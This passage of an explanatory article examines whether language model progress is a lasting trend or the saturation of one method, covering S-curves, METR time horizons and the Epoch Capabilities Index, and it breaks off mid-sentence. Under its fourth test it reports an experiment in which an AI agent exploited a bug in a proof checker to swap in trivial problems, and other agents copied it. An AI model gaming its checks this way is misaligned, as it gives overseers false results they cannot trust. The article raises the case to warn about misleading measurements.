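# Will language models keep improving at the recent pace? Telling a lasting trend from diminishing returns on one method

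## What is the difference between a trend of improvement and the refinement of one method?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. By picking one and repeating the step, it can produce whole answers, essays or computer programs. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted in a process called training. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, could continue a news story for a few paragraphs before it became incoherent. GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer university examination questions and write working code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, already listed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum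 computers, among the products of AI runs.

People disagree about how long language models' recent progress can last. The gains so far may have come from developers refining one method, which will yield less and less, or from a succession of methods, in which case progress could continue after any one of them stops producing gains.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run a vast collection of text through the network and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Post-training covers everything after that, including training on examples of good answers and on human ratings. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. A reasoning model has learned, largely through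 RL, to write out long working before it answers. Inference is the use of the model after training, when its parameters stay fixed. It also takes computing power, and longer working takes more.

According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have over the past year begun to match and overtake pre-training in their use of compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires. These later stages often use artificially generated RL tasks. Each stage offers its own ways to improve a model, and these can run out in one stage while another is still early in its development.

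### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period:

y(t) = y₀ · e^(gt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, g the growth rate and e the constant 2.718. The quantity doubles every 0.69/g years and follows a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

An S-curve, also called a sigmoid, starts in the same way and ends at a ceiling. Its usual formula is the logistic curve:

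y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the steepness, and m is the midpoint, or inflection point, after which each period adds less than the one before. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as K · e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. The relative growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), so it has fallen by only a tenth when the curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half at the midpoint.

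### Where the idea comes from

The distinction is older than language models. In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Dosi (1982) compared technology to science, where researchers work for long periods within a shared paradigm. Dosi described continuous change as progress along a trajectory set by the paradigm, and linked discontinuities to new paradigms. In 1986 the management consultant Richard Foster described the shape of such a trajectory. Research on a new technology brings little progress at first, then a lot, then little again as the technology nears a physical limit. Foster plotted progress against research effort, which doesn't necessarily grow steadily over time.

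In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT's business school, Murray (2008) illustrated the pattern with phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in paints and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at several companies spent about 100 person-years on better ways of making it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 person-years between 1958 and 1972 achieved little, and progress eventually stopped. A rival raw material, orthoxylene, had more potential because a pound of it gives 1.4 pounds of product, against 1.2 for naphthalene. But orthoxylene cost too much until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made it plentiful.

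A method is a recipe for making the product better, and work on the naphthalene process refined one method. The frontier trend was the yield that the best available process could reach, whatever its raw material. For language models, it is the path over time of the best model available, whatever method produced it. Progress on one method usually follows an S-curve, but the frontier can keep improving after that method levels off if a new one arrives in time. Whether it does can depend on costs outside the laboratory, as it did with the price of orthoxylene.

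The history of the official airspeed record includes one case in which a new method took over from an old one and another in which no successor arrived. Propeller aircraft with piston engines raised the record from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in April 1939, but their progress was slowing by then. The record rose by 280 km/h between late 1923 and late 1934, but by only 46 km/h in the next four and a half years. Piston aircraft have hardly improved since. In 2017 the fastest of them reached 855 km/h in level flight, 13 per cent above the 1939 record.

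Jets took the airspeed record in 1945 at 976 km/h. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record grew by an average of 16 miles (26 km) per hour each year up to the last record flight before the British Fairey Delta 2 jet took it in 1956. From that flight until 1965, it grew by 129 miles (208 km) per hour each year. The American SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets (jets that use the aircraft's own speed to compress the air), reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, a record that still stands.

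Someone who predicted in 1939 that the speed record would stop rising because propellers were near their limit would have been proved wrong within seven years, despite being right about propellers. Someone who extended the 1956–1965 rate would have expected about 5,600 km/h by 1976. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on this kind of mistake, counts three or four generations of technology in the series. It attributes the halt to ramjets reaching their limit and a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The series also depends on the contest's rules, which exclude the 7,274 km/h flight of the X-15 rocket plane in 1967 because a larger aircraft had carried it aloft.

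Computing is the usual example of a trend that continued as new methods replaced old ones. On the website Edge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on chips, as the fifth paradigm to carry the exponential growth of computing. Engineers had earlier shrunk vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep the vacuum. By then transistors were already used in radios and other niches, and could replace the tubes. Computing and airspeed together show that new methods can sustain a trend for a long time, but that the next one is not guaranteed.

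### A toy example

Suppose five methods follow logistic curves with ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points, and midpoints in years 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 respectively. Each curve has a steepness of 1.5 per year, so it climbs from 18 to 82 per cent of its ceiling in the two years around its midpoint. Total performance is the sum of the curves. In a second scenario, the last two methods are never developed.

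| Year | All five methods | Growth over the year | Three methods only | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | – | 6.2 | – |
| 1 | 13.5 | ×2.2 | 13.5 | ×2.2 |
| 2 | 30.5 | ×2.3 | 30.2 | ×2.2 |
| 3 | 72.2 | ×2.4 | 70.9 | ×2.3 |
| 4 | 145 | ×2.0 | 139 | ×2.0 |
| 5 | 315 | ×2.2 | 288 | ×2.1 |
| 6 | 731 | ×2.3 | 609 | ×2.1 |
| 7 | 1,457 | ×2.0 | 927 | ×1.5 |
| 8 | 3,134 | ×2.2 | 1,063 | ×1.1 |
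| 9 | 7,198 | ×2.3 | 1,099 | ×1.0 |

With all five methods, performance rises about tenfold every three years. A pure exponential at that rate would grow by a factor of 2.15 each year, while the sum of the S-curves grows by a factor of between 2.0 and 2.4. On a logarithmic chart, the sum would look like a straight line with a slight ripple.

In the world with three methods, performance doubles every year through year 6. It can't double again after that because the total can never exceed 1,110 points, but an observer in year 6 would see no sign of this in the growth record. The slowdown first appears in year 7, and by year 8 growth has almost stopped.

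The two worlds are even harder to tell apart for an observer who counts only the best method in each year, which is closer to what people mean by the frontier. Growth then swings between 1.6 and 2.7 even when new methods keep replacing old ones, and the two worlds' records are identical through year 7. The records leave out the difference between the worlds, which is that one of them also has a fast-rising method with 474 points, behind the leader's 818.

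### Why the two cases look alike until late

If two logistic curves have the same early growth, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 10,000, the higher curve will be at only 110 points when the lower one reaches 100. Noise in real measurements can easily hide this gap, which is the only evidence at that stage that one ceiling is ten times the other.

All exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting when a trend will slow. An Astral Codex Ten essay collects cases in which forecasters predicted a slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected additions of solar power to level off, but deployment kept growing at the same rate. These cases were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show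 how often such forecasts fail. Expecting the airspeed record to keep rising at its earlier pace after 1965 is an example of the opposite error. The essay argues that it is better to understand the process behind a trend, as an engineer could have done by working out the top speed of a ramjet.

Real technologies also improve less smoothly than the formula implies. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested ways of forecasting performance on 25 technologies in six markets. Its own model, in which a technology improves in irregular steps separated by waits of irregular length, predicted better than smooth S-curves such as the Bass and Gompertz models. Technologies with long average waits went on to take large steps. A year or two without progress may therefore be a wait between steps, and is weak evidence that a method has reached its ceiling.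 Murray likewise called Foster's curve a tool for asking questions and "not a magic forecasting tool".

It is also hard to decide what counts as one method. Genewein and colleagues describe a single paradigm in which large networks are pre-trained on human text and then tuned in several rounds. They treat additions such as longer memory or learning after release as evolutions of that paradigm, and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture. A paradigm this broad can contain many methods with separate limits, so GPT-2 and the latest reasoning model need not share a limit, though a sceptic may expect them to because both belong to it. Larger pre-training runs and RL on checkable problems, for example, use different data and can stop producing gains at different times, so it makes sense to follow them separately.

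### Four tests

Four tests can help determine whether language models' record shows a trend of improvement or the refinement of one method. Unlike arguments over labels, which will not settle the question, the tests depend on things people can measure.

1. Hold the method fixed and measure the return to more input. For pre-training this means using the same recipe with more compute and seeing how much better the model becomes. The naphthalene figures are a result of this kind, since they set progress against person-years. Performance over time can mislead: Murray cites a study of disk drives in which storage density rose by a steady 34 per cent a year from 1970 to 1989, while the return per unit of engineering effort was increasing. The reverse can happen too, when fast-growing effort covers up a falling return. Shrinking returns do not always mean that a ceiling is near, because some methods,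 pre-training among them, follow a power law, in which each further gain takes a multiple of the previous input.

2. See whether the frontier keeps its rate when an old method slows. This is the most direct evidence of a succession, and it is available only after a method has slowed. One successful handover makes the next more believable without ensuring it. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts to come in response to a ceiling, as researchers look for a way past it, but they also consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

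3. Separate gains from better methods from gains bought with more resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, largely through many small changes that add up. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of roughly 11-fold a year in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. With flat spending the same sum would give 4.5-fold, if the other two factors held up. A budget cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for very long, so a record that depends on spending has an earlier end in view than one that depends on ideas.

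4. Check tasks that training did not target. Developers can raise a score by training on problems that resemble the test, and a run of rising scores may then reflect a narrow method applied to one subject after another. Genewein and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can exhaust fixed benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or fit a system to their quirks. They describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove ever harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Anyone who looked only at the number of accepted proofs would have recorded an improvement in mathematics.

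## How is progress measured from GPT-2 to today's models?

All four tests need a measure of performance that works for both GPT-2 and the models of late 2026, and no single exam provides one. GPT-2 would score zero on an exam hard enough to separate today's best models, which would all get full marks on an exam that suited GPT-2. Two organisations have therefore joined many tests into one scale. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The research group Epoch AI works out how hard each test is from the scores of the models that took it, and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

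### Why a single benchmark fills up

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of problems a model gets right, so it can't rise above 100. On GPQA Diamond, for example, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the best models scored about 75 per cent in December 2024 and 85 per cent by the following October, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). In December 2025 the developers' own figures were 93.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and 93.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). Any later model could gain six or seven points at most, however much better it was. If some of the official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100.

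A score flattens either because the models have stopped improving or because they can already answer all the test's questions. Harder tests help to tell which. GPT-5.2 reached 100 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, so later models can't score higher, and a flat line on AIME after 2025 is no evidence of a stall. Over the same year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 per cent to 41. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, it rose from about 10 per cent to 40.

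The bottom of the scale has the same problem. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25 per cent whether it is slightly or far too weak for the test. A benchmark can separate models only while they score between chance and the maximum, and they pass through that range quickly.

How close a model comes to a test's maximum score can also depend on the software around the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that this score relied on OpenAI's own supporting software, and that the same model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software.

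### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's scale, which is measured in human working time and so has no upper limit.

METR began by collecting tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the tasks range from 66 single steps of software work, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, to research problems on which most human experts can make some progress in eight hours. The shortest tasks are easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability.

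METR then times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools such as a command line. A program marks each attempt as a pass or fail, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

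Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model so that the predicted chances of success match the observed passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The result is a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two covers the same distance along the horizontal axis as going from one hour to two. The curve describes one model on many tasks and doesn't show whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

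The same curve gives the length at which a model succeeds four times in five:

80 per cent horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the first formula gives GPT-5 a 66 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so someone who needs reliable work has to use a much shorter horizon than the 50 per cent horizon.

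A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's scale needs no human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is low when its questions range widely in difficulty. The predicted score is:

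score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the recorded scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. If GPT-4 shares one benchmark with a weaker model and another with a stronger one, the fit can place all three on the same scale.

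The formula is close to METR's, with C replacing the logarithm of the time horizon and D replacing the logarithm of task length. But METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from which models fail.

WinoGrande, for example, tests everyday reasoning about what a word in a sentence refers to. Ho and colleagues fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. They estimated the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 1.81. That gives a predicted WinoGrande score of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.81)), or 86 per cent. GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 gives 93 per cent.

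The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, just as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. The two models are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one of those units equals about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, which shifts most scores a little but leaves the two anchors unchanged, so comparisons should use scores from the same refit.

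### The generations on both scales

The ECI scores below come from Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. A dash means the measurements used here include no figure.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 × 10²¹ | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 9 seconds | – |
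| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | – | 36 seconds | 113 (105–118) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 minutes | 126 (121–130) |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes | 143 (141–144) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | – | 138 (135–139) |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 2 hours | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | 3 hours | 150 (anchor) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours | 155 (153–157) |
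| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | – | – | 162 (159–165) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | – | 162 (159–166) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | – | – | – |

OpenAI published the compute figure for GPT-3, but the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are rough outside estimates. Developers have released too little information about later models for a firm number.

The time horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from METR's original tasks. The later ones come from a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, and most are taken from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The ECI data begin in 2023, so the index has no scores for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and its score for GPT-3.5 is for a version from June 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the September refit and now have the two highest scores on the index, according to Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2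 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

Only the time horizon covers the whole period, by joining two sets of tasks. The ECI covers less than four years, but it includes several 2026 models that have no time horizon in the table.

### How firm the readings are

The longest time horizons are the least certain. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee points out that the model's 12-hour horizon has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The increase from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 two months earlier may therefore be partly noise. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements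 above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

METR (2026) tested how much its analysis choices affect the 50 per cent time horizon it estimates for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of them have a large influence. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50 per cent horizon fell to 9 hours, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. The steeper curve also nearly doubled the 80 per cent horizon, to over 2 hours.

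Human timings are scarce for the longest tasks, where they matter most. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only 5 of them. It estimated the other lengths, and thinks only about 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the longest estimates are likely to be too high. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

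In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, partly because the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. METR thinks its timings are probably too long, since the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does that work every day. This is a good reason to distrust the number of hours, but a weaker objection to the trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a real expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. The trend is wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task, which METR can hardly check because it has so few timings of long tasks. Witkin also objects that the tasks are tidier than real work, which concerns how far the gains carry over to other tasks.

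Revisions to the measurements have also changed the trend. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Estimated horizons fell for early models and rose for recent ones, so estimated growth since 2023 became faster although the models had not changed. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and a later GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and the correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. These changes are small compared with the growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours, but large enough to matter when judging whether the pace has changed in the past year.

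METR has since extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some estimated to be far longer than the originals. Longer tasks can put an upper bound on stronger models' horizons, but they are also the hardest to time people on.

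The ECI has different weaknesses. It gives each model a single score, which hides differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. The index also inherits any flaws in its benchmarks, including those that developers have trained towards. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and two models from July 2026 (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) all score between 161 and 163, with intervals about six points wide, so the scores can't show which of the four is best, though all four are clearly above GPT-5.

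### The same record on different scales

Even perfect measurements would leave room for disagreement about whether progress is slowing, because the answer depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts METR's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), by this formula:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

With it, we can express one steady series of improvements in several ways. The table below shows four imaginary models, each 20 ECI points above the last. The easy test is WinoGrande. The hard test is invented, with the same slope as WinoGrande and a difficulty of 4 in the paper's units, or about 182 on the ECI.

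| ECI | Easy test | Hard test | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 86% | 10% | 8 minutes |
| 150 | 93% | 21% | 3 hours |
| 170 | 97% | 38% | 67 hours |
| 190 | 99% | 58% | about 1,500 hours |

If the models came out at equal intervals, gains on the easy test would shrink from 7 points to 4 and then 2, as if progress were petering out. On the hard test, gains would grow from about 10 points to about 20, which looks like acceleration. On the ECI, the models would lie on a straight line. Their time horizons would grow exponentially, multiplying by 22 at every step, and on a chart with a linear axis the first two models would be indistinguishable from zero. The last two rows go beyond any model in the September refit and only illustrate the arithmetic.

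The real scores show a similar pattern. The best GPQA Diamond score rose by about 18 points between December 2024 and December 2025. It can rise by only about 6 more, so progress on that test will look slow after 2025. The top ECI score rose by 12 points over the same year, from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by another 7 in the six months to June 2026. Anyone who claims that progress has slowed therefore needs to specify the scale and how much room for improvement it had left.

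### Does capability have a natural unit?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these scales is the correct one. Claiming that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires an interval scale, on which each extra unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Benchmarks and time horizons measure things related to capability, but nobody knows how they map onto capability itself. A small increase in a score might reflect a large increase in what a model can do, or the reverse. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, the first rare successes could matter more than any later gain in reliability. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better, but argues that the scores can't establish how much better.

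The argument undermines statements such as "GPT-5 is twice as capable as GPT-4", which have no clear meaning on any of these scales. It is less of a problem for comparisons of speed within one scale. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress against the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For example, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, was better than GPT-4 by half that gap. Such a ratio doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. It also has a definite meaning in test results, because on any given benchmark each ECI point multiplies the predicted odds of a right answer by the same factor. If the ECI rises twice as fast in one year as in the year before, the logarithm of those odds also rises twice as fast. As Lewis says, it remains open whether this is twice as much progress in some deeper sense.

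Some findings hold when the scale changes. If progress stops completely, it stops on every scale. A sudden change of pace also appears on every scale, provided the scores are not stuck at a floor or ceiling. Suppose the ECI rises by 6 points a year until a certain date and by 12 points a year afterwards. Converting the scores into hours stretches the steps just before and just after that date by the same factor, so the pace in hours doubles there too. A gradual change can appear on one scale and not another, since steady growth on the ECI is accelerating growth in hours. Evidence of a sudden break, such as one at the arrival of reasoning models, therefore depends less on the choice of scale than a claim that progress has been gradually speeding up or slowing down for years.

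## What produced the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4?

OpenAI took four years to go from GPT-2, which had a 50 per cent time horizon of two seconds, to GPT-4, which had one of four minutes. It mostly increased scale, training similar networks to predict text with far more computing each time. The main addition was post-training on human feedback, which came with GPT-3.5.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
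|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | unpublished | unpublished |
| Training text | 40 GB | 570 GB | unpublished | unpublished |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2–4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ | unpublished | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Post-training | none | none | human feedback | human feedback |
| New ability | attempts tasks it never trained for | picks up a task from a few examples | follows plain instructions | passes the bar exam |

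Estimates of GPT-2's training compute differ by a factor of two.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3: one recipe at two sizes

Before GPT-2, researchers usually trained a program to answer questions or summarise articles by giving it thousands of examples of that task. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reported that a network could begin to learn such tasks just by predicting the text of millions of web pages. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four systems trained on the test's 127,000 examples. It got only 4 per cent right on Natural Questions, which asks for facts without supplying a passage.

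For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's architecture except that some layers compared each word with only part of the preceding text. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters and was trained on about 14 times as much text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, called the two models "functionally similar" and reported that participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come from size alone.

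GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA and 14.6 per cent on Natural Questions. Its Natural Questions score rose to 29.9 per cent with few-shot learning, which adds worked examples of the task to the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers, unscramble words, and use an invented word correctly after reading one definition. It still did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

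The ability to learn from examples in the prompt grew with model size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy but raised GPT-3's from 76 to 86 per cent.

Shortly before GPT-3, doubling the size of the best model had improved the record on the LAMBADA benchmark by only 1.5 points. From that single doubling, some researchers concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3, about ten times larger than the previous record-holder, then beat the record by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 18 with them. Some of the test passages had accidentally been included in GPT-3's training text, but Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to the result.

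### GPT-3.5: training on human feedback

GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so it did not always do what people asked. Given a question, it might continue with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained it to follow requests. People wrote good responses to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. People then ranked several responses to the same request, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce responses that the second network rated highly.

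OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. When GPT-3's prompt included examples, however, judges preferred the large InstructGPT only 71 per cent of the time, so users who knew how to prompt GPT-3 could already get some of what people liked about InstructGPT.

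GPT-3.5 came out of this line of work. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) gave one version of the model the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. It answered 50.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and reached a passing standard in two subjects, evidence and torts. They expected a language model to pass the whole multiple-choice part in the near future.

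How much post-training adds depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of openly available models from 2022 to 2026. Models with only pre-training scored close to the best post-trained models with the same pre-training compute on tests of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and following instructions. For a given amount of pre-training compute, the best mathematics scores also kept rising, while the best scores on four of the six tests stayed nearly the same from one period to the next. Models seem to have gained most of their knowledge in pre-training and much of their ability to apply it in post-training.

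### GPT-4: a larger run with a predictable result

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, points out that OpenAI cited competition as its reason for giving no details of how it assembled GPT-4's dataset or trained the model. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from scale, better data or better post-training.

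One published result shows that pre-training was still behaving as a single method. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained smaller models the same way as GPT-4, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to their prediction errors. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final error, and the forecast was very accurate.

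An early analysis placed GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on the bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Eric Martínez that put it at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th of those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, which look most like legal work, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. GPT-4 was still a large advance on GPT-3.5.

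### The scaling law of 2020

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's error because its researchers had been studying such curves for years. They measure error by the loss, the average of −ln(p) over unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token (word or word fragment) that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5 per cent, and a loss of 2 to about 14 per cent.

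Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed three power laws:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. Each formula applies when the other inputs do not limit the model's performance. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers.

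The exponent 0.050 determines how much the loss falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss requires increasing compute by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, about a million. By the same formula, the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, between 5,000-fold and 10,000-fold, would lower the loss by only 35 to 37 per cent.

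Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Over the next two years, several companies trained larger models on about the same amount of text.

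Kaplan and colleagues noticed a contradiction in the advice. The amount of training text would grow so slowly that large models would eventually have too little to learn from, and the formulas would then give different values for the loss. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. A few months later, GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of that estimate. GPT-4 used about twenty times the estimate, but by then researchers had changed the balance between model size and text.

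### The correction of 2022

The change came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and described their losses with one formula:
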